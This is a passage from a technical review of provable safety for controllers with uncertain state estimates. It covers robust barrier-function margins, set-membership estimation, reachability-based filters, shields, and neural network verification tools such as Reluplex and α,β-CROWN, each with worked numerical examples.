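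For the robot and the wall, γ₁ = 0.2 and γ₂ = 0.1 give a speed limit equal to the estimate minus 0.3. The theorem guarantees the original set for errors up to 0.2 m. For an error of 0.4 m, it guarantees a set that extends 0.1 m past the edge, and a robot whose estimate is always 0.4 m too high does end up there. The guarantee is then useful only if the designer placed the edge at least 0.1 m in front of the wall, because otherwise the enlarged set includes collisions. Although the controller can run without a value for ε, the designer needs one to know which set is safe.

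Larger values of γ₁ and γ₂ do not always help. They can make the action change more steeply with the estimate, which raises D for the same sensor error. They also make the controller more conservative. In one simulation, a robot in a corridor was given a path that went outside the walls, and the sensor error always made the robot seem closer to the centre than it was. The ordinary filter failed with an error of 0.1. With γ₁ and γ₂ both at 2, the robot was safe at that error but stayed near the middle of the corridor and barely followed the path.

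The paper also compares its method with the measurement-robust condition on a system that starts slightly outside the safe set. When the error exceeds a certain size, the state grows without limit under the measurement-robust controller but stays bounded under the new controller. This is an advantage for recovery, although the measurement-robust theorem does not cover starting points outside the safe set.

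### Tuning the margin while driving

A fixed margin slows a robot even where its estimate is good or the obstacles are far away. In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) therefore choose new values of γ₁ and γ₂ at every control step. Their program samples 100 states within the current error bound, computes the filter's action at each, and sets D to the largest difference between these actions and the action at the estimate. It then searches for the γ₁ and γ₂ that enlarge the guaranteed set least. The search took about 13 milliseconds on their robot, within the 20 available per step.

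The theorem behind the method guarantees that the system stays in the original set if the error is small enough relative to γ₁, and in an enlarged set otherwise. The program only approximates what the theorem requires, because its 100 samples may not include the state where the action differs most.

Daş and colleagues tested the method on a tracked robot that had to pass two obstacles on a raised concrete platform. The robot estimated its position from a camera and motion sensors. Online tuning and a fixed margin both kept it safe, but it spent 16.6 seconds away from its reference path with online tuning and 35.8 seconds with the fixed margin. Another version reduced the margin as the robot got farther from the edge of the safe set but ignored changes in the sensor error. This version was safe in simulation but broke the safety limit on the real robot. With no margin, the robot drove off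 the platform and tipped over.

These runs are demonstrations and do not establish a failure rate. The error bound was also a 95 per cent confidence region. About one error in twenty falls outside such a region even if the estimator's statistics are right, so a guarantee that assumes bounded error does not carry over to the robot.

### Staying where the safe direction is known

Sometimes the estimate does not show which way to push. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2026) gives the example x′ = x + u, where x must stay between −1 and 1 and drifts away from zero without control. With h = 1 − x² and α(h) = h, suppose the estimate is 0 and the error bound ε is 0.6. The barrier condition requires u to be at most −0.067 if x is really 0.6, and at least 0.067 if x is really −0.6, so no action meets the condition in both cases.

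The same example shows how conservative the Lipschitz constants can make the measurement-robust condition. If ε is at most 0.577, then for any estimate there is an action that meets the original condition for every possible x. But the measurement-robust condition is guaranteed to permit an action only if ε is below about 0.155.

The paper's method keeps the machine away from states where the safe direction changes. That direction is the sign of ∇h·g, so the method adds a second barrier function, h₂ = ∇h·g − c, where c is a small positive number. While h₂ is at least zero, a large enough push in the positive direction always meets the condition for h. The filter must also keep h₂ from falling below zero, so it needs the safe direction for h₂ as well. If that direction changes too, the method adds a third function, and so on until it reaches one whose direction never changes.

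In this version of the vehicle example, the forward speed is fixed at 1 m/s and the only action is the sideways speed. The function h is the squared distance from the obstacle's centre minus 0.25², so ∇h·g is 2y, where y is the sideways position. With c = 0.1, h₂ is at least zero when the vehicle is 5 cm or more to the left of the centre line. Moving left always raises h₂, so two functions are enough. A vehicle that starts in this region stays there and passes on the left. As with hysteresis, it keeps to one side, and here it never returns to the line where its choice would change.

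The guarantee holds for any bounded error, but only on part of the original safe set. The vehicle must start in that part, and its estimate must confirm this. With ε = 0.1 m, the estimate must be at least 0.15 m to the left. The proof also assumes a single action of unlimited size. A vehicle that touches the obstacle 5 cm from the centre line would have to move sideways at 4.9 m/s to get round it. The guarantee does not cover the example x′ = x + u, where pushing away from one limit brings the system closer to the other.

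In a simulation from the paper, with errors of up to 0.5 in each of two coordinates, several runs using a filter that finds a safe action whenever one exists still ended in a region where no safe action existed. Runs using the recursive method avoided that region.

### Margins that depend on where perception works

All these guarantees depend on an error bound, and a learned perception system can be accurate on familiar scenes and badly wrong on others. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, bound the error by the distance from the training data. If the error at the training points is at most R and grows by at most S per metre away from them, then

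error ≤ R + S × distance

The distance depends in turn on the error, because a controller that works from wrong positions strays from its planned route. If the plan itself stays within P of the training data, and each metre of perception error pushes the vehicle at most Φ metres off course, then

distance ≤ P + Φ × error

Substituting one inequality into the other gives

error ≤ (R + S × P) / (1 − S × Φ)

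provided that S × Φ is less than 1. For example, let R = 0.05 m, S = 0.2, P = 0.25 m and Φ = 2. The error is then at most 0.17 m, and the vehicle stays within 0.58 m of the training data. The bound on S must hold out to that distance. If S were 0.5, S × Φ would be 1 and there would be no bound, because errors could take the vehicle to places where perception is worse, which would cause larger errors.

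The guaranteed set is thus a neighbourhood of the training data, and it is safe only if it contains no obstacles. The proof requires known linear dynamics. The paper describes a class of systems for which the limit on S × Φ is necessary, because some perception error with slope S makes the system unstable if the controller violates the limit.

The paper tested the method on synthetic images of a moving white circle and on dashboard images from the driving simulator CARLA. Controllers designed with the limit stayed near the training data, while standard controllers drifted away from it until perception failed.

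Because a vehicle cannot always stay in conditions covered by its training data, *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) widens the margin when the input looks unfamiliar. Its perception network has a separate uncertainty score, which should be high for inputs unlike the training data. Using familiar data with known true states, Yun and Azizan discard outliers and find the largest remaining ratio of actual error to uncertainty score. While the vehicle is driving, the controller multiplies the current score by that ratio and uses the result as ε in the measurement-robust condition.

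The study compared two ways to compute the score. Deep Ensembles trains several networks from different random starting points and measures how much their outputs differ. SCOD needs only one network and measures how unusual an input is relative to the training data. In a simulation of a small racing car with a laser scanner, the perception network had been trained on round obstacles with radii of 0.1 to 0.5 m. The test obstacles were squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 m. Each filter was tested in 1,000 runs.

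| Filter | Reached goal | Deadlocked | Collided | True distance within the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% | – |
| ATOM-CBF with SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% | 20.6% |
| ATOM-CBF with Deep Ensembles | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% | 70.3% |

The last column shows that the margin was not a valid error bound. With SCOD, the true distance lay outside the margin about four times in five, so the theorem cannot explain why the car never crashed. The result also depended on which outliers Yun and Azizan discarded. When they kept nearly all of the data, the largest ratio rose and the car with SCOD deadlocked in 71.7 per cent of runs.

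In a second simulation, a four-legged robot trained on spheres in clear scenes had to avoid a cube in fog. It collided in 97 per cent of runs without a margin and in none with a margin based on either score. With 100 runs per filter, zero collisions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. The robot had no goal to reach, so the test could not show whether it had become too cautious to be useful. Neither simulation included a large fixed margin for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from adapting the margin.

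### How large a gap between scores protects a choice

A margin in distance does not stop a controller from changing its mind. For a controller that scores its actions, the relevant quantity is the action margin, which must exceed twice the largest error in the scores. If each score changes by at most L per metre of position, a sensor error of up to ε shifts it by at most Lε, so the choice cannot flip if

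action margin > 2Lε

In the earlier example, left scores 0.9 and right scores 0.6, so the margin is 0.3. With ε = 0.1 m and L = 1 per metre, 2Lε is 0.2, which is less than the margin, so the choice is secure. With L = 2 per metre, 2Lε is 0.4, which is more than the margin, so the choice may change.

This test can be too strict, because scores often rise and fall together. If both scores fall equally as the vehicle nears the obstacle, their difference does not change. A bound on the slope of the difference gives a sharper test. Either bound can be hard to obtain for a large network. Randomised smoothing needs neither bound. It adds noise to the input many times and counts the resulting choices, but its guarantee is only statistical.

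A secure choice can still be unsafe, because the inequality shows only that the controller chooses what it would have chosen with perfect sensing. If the controller has learned to drive forward into a certain kind of obstacle, it will do so reliably when the action margin is large. The scores may also differ widely when a collision is already unavoidable.

*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) studies whether score gaps indicate danger in practice, using agents that play the Atari games Pong and Beamrider. It defines the criticality of a moment as the average reward that an agent loses if random actions replace its own for a given number of steps. Measuring criticality directly takes many simulated replays, so the paper estimates it from the gap between the scores of the best and worst actions, which is available immediately. It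 then calculates how many random actions the agent can tolerate, with high confidence, before its expected loss exceeds a chosen limit, and calls this number a safety margin.

For one Beamrider agent, 47 per cent of its losses fell within the lowest 5 per cent of these margins, more than nine times the share expected if losses were unrelated to the margins. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge that the score gap predicts criticality with limited accuracy. They suggest that a human supervising only that 5 per cent of decisions might prevent almost half of the losses, which assumes that a better action was still available then.

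The study tested random actions, not sensor noise, and its score gap differs from the action margin. Suppose left and right both score 0.9 in front of an obstacle and straight ahead scores 0. The score gap between the best and worst actions is 0.9, which correctly marks the decision as important. The action margin is zero because left and right tie, so even the smallest sensor error can change the choice. A monitor for dithering would need both numbers, because the danger is greatest where the choice matters and noise can easily reverse it.

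## Proofs for controllers that need one action safe in every possible state

A controller can also keep the whole uncertainty set, rather than a single best estimate, and look for a common safe action, one that is safe for every state in the set. Because the set contains the true state, the action is safe for the true state. The argument does not use probabilities, so a barely possible state counts as much as the most likely one.

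### Keeping track of the possible states

*Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional information state* (2023) traces worst-case control of uncertain systems to Hans Witsenhausen's 1966 doctoral thesis. His 1968 paper, *Sets of possible states of linear systems given perturbed observations*, studied the set of all states compatible with the readings so far, assuming only that every error lies in a known bounded set. Engineers now call this approach set-membership estimation.

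Each update widens the set of possible states to account for movement, then narrows it using a new reading. Suppose the sideways position of the vehicle from the first section is between −0.3 and 0.3 m, and the vehicle then moves left by 0.5 m, give or take 0.05 m for wheel slip. Its new position must be between 0.15 and 0.85 m. A new reading of 0.4 m with ε = 0.3 m allows positions from 0.1 to 0.7 m. The new set contains the positions that fit both the motion and the reading, which are those from 0.15 to 0.7 m. If no position fits both, then the noise bound or the motion model must be wrong.

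With several state variables, the exact set soon becomes unwieldy. When each error has its own limit at every instant, no finite list of numbers describes the set in general (Bertsekas and Rhodes, 1971). Fred Schweppe had proposed enclosing it in an ellipsoid, which needs only a centre and a matrix for its shape, or 14 numbers for a state with four variables. Bertsekas and Rhodes derived a simpler ellipsoid by replacing the separate limits with one limit on the total error over the run. Under that single limit, the exact set is an ellipsoid whose centre obeys the same equations as a Kalman filter. The weight their method gives each new reading does not depend on the readings, so an engineer can compute it in advance.

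An ellipsoid that encloses the exact set of possible states also contains some impossible ones. These extra states cannot invalidate the safety guarantee, but they can make the controller reject a safe action. Bertsekas and Rhodes could not say in general how closely their ellipsoid fits the exact set.

Bertsekas and Rhodes later turned from estimation to control. In *Sufficiently informative functions and the minimax feedback control of uncertain dynamic systems* (1973), they treated the choice of actions as a game against the worst possible errors. They also defined what a controller has to remember in this game, which is a summary of past readings that keeps everything relevant to later decisions.

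### A worked example

Let the vehicle's action be its velocity, with forward speed v and leftward speed w. The function h is the squared distance from the obstacle's centre minus 0.0625, the square of the obstacle's radius, and α(h) = h. The vehicle is 1 m short of the centre. It knows this distance exactly but is unsure of its sideways position y. The barrier condition is then

−2v + 2yw ≥ −(1 + y² − 0.0625)

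which limits the forward speed:

v ≤ 0.469 + y²/2 + yw

A common safe action has to satisfy this for every possible y, so the lowest limit applies. The table gives that limit for two uncertainty sets of the same width.

| Possible sideways positions | Forward limit, no sideways motion | Forward limit, moving left at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 to 0.3 m | 0.47 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| 0.2 to 0.8 m | 0.49 m/s | 0.69 m/s |

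When the set of possible states straddles the obstacle's centre line, moving left takes the vehicle away from the obstacle if the vehicle is on the left, but toward the centre line if it is on the right. The second case sets the limit, so moving sideways in either direction only lowers the permitted forward speed. When the whole set is on the left, moving left helps in every possible state.

If the controller proposes driving straight ahead at 1 m/s while the set straddles the centre line, the nearest permitted action is driving straight ahead at 0.47 m/s. If the set continues to straddle the line, the permitted speed keeps falling as the vehicle advances. After three seconds the vehicle is 8 cm from the obstacle's edge, and it never gets past the obstacle.

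At the start, the condition would have let the vehicle stop advancing and move left at up to 1.7 m/s. Moving left at 1 m/s for half a second, with no slip, would have shifted its uncertainty set to between 0.2 and 0.8 m, where the forward limit is higher. The filter did not choose this because it selects the action closest to the controller's proposal, and moving left is far from the proposed motion straight ahead. At 8 cm from the edge, the same condition allows a leftward speed of only 0.22 m/s. The vehicle should therefore leave the unclear region early, so that the set no longer straddles the centre line by the time the obstacle is close.

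### Finding the common action fast enough

In this example the worst position is easy to find. In general, the uncertainty set contains infinitely many states, each with its own barrier condition, and the filter has only a few milliseconds. Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026), in *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties*, reduce these conditions to a problem that standard software can solve at every step.

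At any one state, the barrier condition has the form

a·u + b ≥ 0

where a = ∇h·g is the effect of the action on h, and b = ∇h·f + α(h) is the slack that remains if the controller does nothing. Each possible state gives one pair (a, b), and a common safe action satisfies the inequality for all the pairs.

It is important to keep each a with its own b. The paper's example is the system

x′ = x(x² − 1.1025) + (1 − x²)u

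with h = 1 − x². The estimate is 1 and the true state is between 0.95 and 1.05. At 0.95, a is −0.185 and b is 0.459. At 1.05, a is 0.215 and b is −0.103. The action u = 2 gives 0.09 at the lower end and 0.33 at the upper end, and it also satisfies the condition everywhere in between. A standard robust method that bounds a and b separately has to allow for a = −0.185 together with b = −0.103. No state has that pair, but because of it the method finds no safe action.

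The measurement-robust condition from the previous section also has no solution here. Since a = 0 at the estimate, no action helps satisfy the condition, and larger actions increase the required margin.

Tan and colleagues first replace the set of pairs with its convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains it. This rules out no additional actions, because every point in the hull is a weighted average of pairs in the original set. If a·u + b is at least zero for each of those pairs, it is at least zero for any weighted average of them.

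The hull also shows when no common safe action exists. In the previous section, the system x′ = x + u had no safe action when x could be either 0.6 or −0.6. Those states give the pairs (−1.2, −0.08) and (1.2, −0.08), so the hull contains their midpoint, (0, −0.08). No value of u can make 0·u − 0.08 positive. Tan and colleagues prove that if actions can be as large as necessary, a common safe action exists whenever the hull contains no point with a = 0 and b ≤ 0.

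The next step uses duality, a standard tool of optimisation. Suppose the hull has flat faces, so that it consists of all pairs η with Cη ≤ d for a known matrix C and vector d. For a given action, finding the worst pair is a minimisation problem. Its dual is a maximisation problem with one non-negative multiplier for each face, and the two problems have the same optimal value. Any multipliers that satisfy the dual's constraints prove a lower bound on the worst case. The filter can therefore search for an action u and multipliers λ ≥ 0 together, with

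Cᵀλ = −(u, 1) and dᵀλ ≤ 0

If it finds them, the worst case is at least zero and the action is safe for every possible state. Choosing the action closest to the controller's proposal under these constraints is a quadratic program, the type of problem an ordinary safety filter solves. If the hull is an ellipsoid, the problem becomes a semidefinite program, which standard solvers also handle.

Real hulls seldom have exactly either shape, so the filter encloses each hull in one of them. In a simulation with a position, a velocity and an error of up to δ in each, Tan and colleagues used a shape built from 16 directions. In runs from ten starting points, the system left the safe set under the ordinary filter for every δ above zero, and the measurement-robust condition had no solution when δ exceeded 0.1. The new filter kept the system safe at every δ tested. It also kept a simulated Segway safe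 when the state estimate always made the Segway seem safer than it was. The proof does not strictly cover the Segway run, because the enclosing ellipsoid was built from 1,000 sampled states and could miss states between them.

The safety theorem assumes that a common safe action exists at every moment. But an action that is safe now may lead to a situation with no common safe action, and Tan and colleagues leave ruling this out to future work.

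### When only the safe direction is common

*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) shows that in some systems a controller can stay safe even when it cannot find one action that is safe in every possible state. GUARDIAN is a safety filter for machines that use a neural network to estimate their state, for example from camera images. It assumes that noise or an attacker has changed each number in the sensor reading by no more than a known amount.

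At every step, a neural network verifier computes bounds on the network's estimate of the state over all the readings that could be the true one. GUARDIAN then widens these bounds by the network's largest error on unaltered readings, which engineers have to establish after training. The resulting box contains the true state. Its size varies with the reading because some images are easier to corrupt than others.

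To decide which actions are safe, GUARDIAN uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which treats control as a game between the controller and the disturbances. Let c(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest violation, positive while the state breaks no rule. The value function V(x) is the smallest distance that will ever occur from x onward if the controller does its best and the disturbances do their worst. A computer starts with V = c and repeats the update

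V(x) ← min( c(x), max over u of min over d of V(next state) )

where d is the disturbance, until V stops changing. The safe set contains the states where V is at least zero. The vehicle in the first section that was 0.2 m from the obstacle and closing at 1 m/s had a positive c but a negative V, because no action could prevent the crash.

GUARDIAN accepts the controller's proposed action if V stays at or above zero at the next step for every state in the box and every disturbance. Otherwise it chooses the action whose worst case is best. Even that worst case may be negative, for example if a poor image makes the box so large that it extends past the edge of the safe set. Two assumptions rescue the guarantee:

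- Near the edge of the safe set, V is smooth, and for any group of neighbouring states there is one direction of action that never lowers V for any of them. This is a uniform safe control direction.
- The box is small enough that, whenever the filter intervenes, each possible state either belongs to such a group or is so far inside the safe set that no action could take it out in one step.

The proof shows that if the true state is safe at one step, it is also safe at the next. If the proposed action passed the test, the next state is safe. If it failed, the filter applies the maximum push in the common direction. By the definition of the safe set, some action would keep the true state safe, although the filter cannot identify that action without access to the true state. That action cannot go farther in the common direction than the maximum push, and going farther never lowers V. The maximum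 push is therefore at least as good, so the next state is safe.

This argument suits a runway because, if the aircraft may be near the left edge, steering right helps wherever it is in the box of possible positions. In Rober and colleagues' simulation, an aircraft taxied at 5 m/s and had to stay within 10 m of the centre line, estimating its position from images reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. An attack on the images steered it off the runway when the GUARDIAN filter was off, but it stayed on the runway when the filter was on. For about 3 m of the run, the box extended past the runway's edge, and the filter commanded a full right turn. Rober and colleagues then simulated 100,000 other paths consistent with the same altered images, and all stayed on the runway.

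In the running example, the first assumption fails around the decision boundary near the obstacle. The safe direction is left for states left of the centre line and right for states right of it, so a box that straddles the line there has no common safe direction. Another of the paper's examples, in which a state must stay between −1 and 1, shows how much uncertainty the method tolerates. The guarantee holds as long as the box does not reach within about 0.01 of both limits at once.

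On that system, the paper also compared GUARDIAN with three of the margin-based filters from the previous section. The sensor was much more sensitive to errors near the lower limit than near the upper one. The filter with fixed γ₁ and γ₂ was equally cautious at both limits, and the version that tunes them while driving crossed the lower limit. The measurement-robust filter was more conservative than GUARDIAN and could no longer find permitted actions when the error in the readings doubled. GUARDIAN stayed safe in both cases and was cautious mainly near the lower limit.

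The main obstacle to wider use is computing the value function, which usually requires a grid over all the state variables. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million grid points and six need a trillion. The proof also covers only one action variable at a time. The paper handled a vehicle with two by splitting it into two independent systems, which is not always possible. The computation needed to bound the network grows more slowly than the grid, as a polynomial in the network's size. In the taxiing test, all the calculations took about 0.03 seconds per step, within the 0.1 seconds available.

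### Choosing from a short list of actions

Some learned controllers score a few separate actions, such as left, right and brake, and have no barrier function. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) applies the worst-case idea to these scores. Its controller finds the lowest score each action could have in any possible state and takes the action whose lowest score is highest.

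For example, suppose the vehicle seems to be slightly left of centre, where steering left scores 0.6, braking 0.5 and steering right 0.4. An ordinary controller steers left. But across the uncertainty set, steering left or right can score anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, while braking always scores 0.5. A controller using the worst-case rule brakes instead. No action can score more than 0.9 in the true state, so braking scores at most 0.4 less than the best action.

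Finding a neural network's exact lowest score over a large set of states takes too long, so the method uses a quick lower bound. In a simulation with pedestrians, this took 1.9 milliseconds per decision instead of 0.3. A slower method with tighter bounds chose the same action more than 99 per cent of the time when the assumed error was below 0.1, so the quick bound's looseness mattered little there.

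The guarantee concerns the network's scores. If the network wrongly gives a high score to an action that leads to a crash, that action's worst-case score may be high too. The rule also has its own decision boundaries, for example where the worst-case scores for left and braking are equal.

Everett and colleagues added the rule to controllers they had trained with perfect readings. In one task, the controller had to balance a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps. When an adversary shifted the readings by up to 0.075, the ordinary controller's average fell from 200 steps to 105. The worst-case rule brought it back to 200 by allowing for errors of 0.1. In the pedestrian simulation, the robot moved at constant speed and could only change its heading. Allowing for larger errors reduced collisions, but the average reward fell sharply once the allowance exceeded about 0.2. With an allowance of 2.0,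 the robot ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal, even with perfect readings. Everett and colleagues attribute some of this to training, because very cautious actions took the robot into situations the network had not learned to score.

The best allowance was close to the actual error when an adversary chose the errors, but smaller than the largest possible error when the errors were random.

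### Shields that track possible states

The network's mistakes carry over into worst-case scores. A shield avoids this by blocking any action that a separate model of the environment shows to be unsafe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), Carr, Junges and colleagues built shields for robots that move on a grid and see only part of it.

The shield keeps a list of the states the robot could be in, given everything it has seen and done. Updating the list requires the possible outcomes of each action, but not their probabilities. A list is *winning* if some policy starting from it is certain to avoid forbidden states and reaches the goal with probability one. The shield permits an action only if every list that could result from it is also winning.

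The probabilities are unnecessary because of a theorem about beliefs, which are probability distributions over the states the robot might be in. Whether a belief is winning depends only on which states it gives non-zero probability. The guarantee that the robot avoids forbidden states still holds if the model includes transitions that never happen, but the model must include every transition that can happen.

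A shield designed only to avoid forbidden states can end up blocking every action. Carr and colleagues therefore also require that the goal remain reachable, which keeps the robot out of dead ends. The robot then eventually reaches the goal if it keeps trying every permitted action, but the theorem gives no limit on how long this takes.

The experiments trained robots on six tasks, with at most one violation possible in each episode. Over 5,000 training episodes, a standard learning algorithm committed 3,153 violations on average without a shield and none with one. When the shield was withdrawn gradually during training, the average was 27, so the robots had learned much of the safe behavior themselves. In a maze of traps, a robot moving at random crashed after about 12 steps. With the shield, a robot still moving at random reached the exit after about 47 steps.

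These grids were small. The evasion task, for example, used a grid 6 squares wide and a model with 4,232 states. A system with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible lists of states, so six states give 63 lists and twenty give more than a million. Practical methods avoid going through every list, but in the worst case the computation still grows exponentially with the number of states.

*Efficient Safety Control Synthesis with Imperfect State Information* (Yang and Ozay, 2020) describes a method that needs less computation, in which the controller uses only the latest reading and doesn't track lists. For each reading in a chosen set, there must be one action that takes every state that could have produced it to a state whose next reading is certain to be in the set. This works only if the controller can pull the system inward by enough to offset the noise. In one example with six states, where readings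 can be off by one place, tracking the lists finds three states from which the system can stay safe, but this method finds none because nothing pulls the system inward.

The method did work for a simulated aircraft that had to taxi within 1 m of a centre line at 5 m/s. A camera under the aircraft pointed down at the painted stripes, and Yang and Ozay assumed errors of at most 0.02 m in position and 0.4 degrees in heading. The aircraft stayed within its limits, although the errors sometimes exceeded the assumed bound near the centre line, where the landing gear hid part of the stripes. There the aircraft was in the middle of its safe set and could tolerate larger errors, but the proof as stated did not cover those moments.

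### Whether worst cases paralyse a controller

An obvious objection is that a controller that must allow for every possible state often has no acceptable action except stopping or retreating. The vehicle in the worked example creeps toward the obstacle without passing it, and the pedestrian robot retreated. Rober, Jia and How report that filters of this kind also stall in their experiments.

A more cautious noise bound makes it harder to find one action that is safe in every possible state. To allow for every possible Gaussian error, a controller would need an infinitely large uncertainty set, so Everett and colleagues suggest allowing for two standard deviations, which covers about 95 per cent of errors. The worst case can also be extremely unlikely. In one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, where a robot has to evade a faster one, the shield blocked moves that would very rarely have caused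 a collision, and it barely improved the average reward.

But much of the paralysis comes from judging one step at a time. In the worked example, the vehicle could safely have moved left at the beginning, and a planner that looks a second ahead would find this move. The rule that stalls the vehicle when its set of possible states straddles the centre line lets it pass when the set is on one side. The shields that require a reachable goal look ahead in this way, but they need a lot of computation.

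A controller can also act to shrink its uncertainty set. In the evasion task, the robot can scan the whole grid instead of moving. In one recorded run, the shield had ruled out moving south or east, so the robot scanned, which left fewer possible states. Similarly, a vehicle can slow down to collect more readings before it reaches the obstacle. This works if the errors are independent between readings, but if the estimate has a constant bias, further readings from the same place rule out nothing new, and the vehicle has to move sideways until its whole uncertainty set is on one side.

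Sometimes no action is safe in every possible state. For example, a vehicle may be unable to stop when the only gap could be on either the left or the right. The worst-case method can detect that no action is safe in both cases, but it gives no reason to prefer either side. To choose, the controller needs information about which side is more likely to be open.

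## Computer verification of trained controllers

A verifier analyzes the trained network itself, whereas margins and safety filters work outside it. Given the network's weights, a region of inputs and a list of unacceptable outputs, the verifier tries to prove that no input in the region produces an unacceptable output. For a noisy sensor, the region is usually a box in which each reading can differ from its true value by up to ε.

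### Two ways to check a box

Most networks that verifiers handle consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Suppose a network with two of them sets the vehicle's forward speed from its measured sideways position y, so that the vehicle slows down near the centre line:

a = max(0, y)

b = max(0, −y)

speed = 4a + 4b

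The vehicle's true position is 0.05 m left of centre and ε is 0.1 m, so y can be anything from −0.05 to 0.15 m. The property to verify is that the speed stays below 0.7 m/s.

An exact solver searches for a counterexample, a reading in the box that gives a speed of 0.7 m/s or more. Each of the two neurons is either on or off, and the network is linear for each combination. With a on and b off, the speed is 4y, so a counterexample needs y to be at least 0.175 m, which is outside the box. With b on and a off, y would have to be −0.175 m or less, which is also outside. The other two combinations occur only at y = 0, where the speed is zero. None of the four cases contains a counterexample, so the property holds.

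A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of them by repairing a trial solution step by step. The paper's example uses the same two neurons without the factor of four, and the task is to find whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. The solver starts with every value at zero and raises the output to 0.5. The output no longer equals the sum of the two neurons, so the solver raises the first neuron to 0.5. For that neuron to give 0.5, the input must also be 0.5. This makes the second neuron's incoming value −0.5, so that neuron stays at zero and all the values are consistent. The solver finds this answer without guessing which neurons are on, which it does only when repairs to the same neuron keep failing.

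Even so, verification remains NP-hard, which Katz and colleagues prove by encoding a logic puzzle called 3-SAT as a network. The puzzle has n clauses of three statements each, and solving it means deciding which statements are true so that every clause contains at least one true statement. If true counts as 1 and false as 0, the formula 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)), which needs only one ReLU, equals 1 when a clause is satisfied and 0 otherwise. A network that adds up the n results can output n only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was always fast could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, and with them every other problem in NP.

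Bound propagation avoids the search by computing an outer bound, a range that certainly contains every possible output. In the example, a is between 0 and 0.15 and b is between 0 and 0.05, so the speed is between 0 and 4 × 0.15 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.8 m/s. An outer bound leads to one of three results:

- If it misses the unacceptable outputs, the property holds.
- If it lies entirely among them, the network violates the property.
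- If it overlaps them in part, as it does here, the verifier has learned nothing.

The bound of 0.8 is too high because it is computed with both neurons at their maximum, which no single reading can cause. Splitting the box at zero removes the problem. For readings from −0.05 to 0, a is zero and the speed is at most 0.2 m/s. For readings from 0 to 0.15, b is zero and the speed is at most 0.6 m/s. Both bounds are below 0.7, so the property holds.

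Modern tools reduce the need for splitting by bounding each neuron with a straight line instead of a number. Over this box, a is never more than 0.75(y + 0.05) and b is never more than 0.25(0.15 − y). Adding the two and multiplying by four gives

speed ≤ 2y + 0.3

which is at most 0.6 m/s, the exact maximum, with no split at all. The lines work better because they keep track of the fact that both neurons depend on the same y. In deeper networks the lines fit less tightly and the tool still has to split, in the worst case exponentially many times.

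In the benchmarks in Marzari and colleagues' survey, many tools took similar times on a standard collision-avoidance problem. On policies for tasks such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft, bound propagation outperformed exact solvers as the number of properties grew. Results from the annual verification competition also favor bound propagation. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting, won in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and again in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Second place in 2026 went to Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

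The competition's largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, although some of its tests alter only a single pixel. The control networks are far smaller. One that stabilises a simulated drone has 275 parameters, and the collision-avoidance networks each have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. Almost all the tests cover a single pass through a network and do not include any vehicle it steers.

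### Boxes that cross a decision boundary

Now let the two neurons be scores, with a for steering left and b for steering right. The controller steers left when y is positive and right when it is negative. No verifier can certify that the controller always steers left over the same box, from −0.05 to 0.15 m, because a reading of −0.03 m makes it steer right. A faster computer or a tighter bound would not change this. Splitting the box lets a verifier certify "left" for the positive readings and "right" for the negative ones, but the vehicle cannot tell which piece a noise-free reading would fall in.

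A verifier can certify a single action only where the true state is more than ε from the decision boundary. Closer to the boundary, an engineer can still check a weaker property, such as that the vehicle never drives straight ahead, but a vehicle that keeps switching between left and right would also pass.

A verifier can also measure how far an input is from the nearest boundary where the controller's choice changes. Katz and colleagues took five arbitrary inputs to a collision-avoidance network and asked whether changing each number in the input by up to δ could alter the network's advice. For one input, the solver found a change of advice at δ = 0.05 and proved that there was none at δ = 0.025, so the distance to the nearest boundary is between 0.025 and 0.05. This measures the distance directly, whereas the test based on action margins relies on a slope that may be much too steep. But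 the proof can be slow. For another input, it took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 and about four hours at δ = 0.1.

Very close to the boundary, the network's answer depends on rounding. Verifiers mostly treat numbers as exact, but computers run networks with limited precision, and two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different scores. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and the judges could in principle count both as right. Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026, under which a counterexample that works only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns its points but no longer counts against a tool that proved the property. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that rounding errors in their solver mean its proofs are not completely guaranteed.

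### One piece of advice and a whole flight

The best-studied case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its original design used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and researchers compressed an early prototype into 45 networks that take up less than 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of five previous pieces of advice and nine values of the time until the aircraft reach the same height. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes as input the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft and the speeds of both. It scores five options: "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

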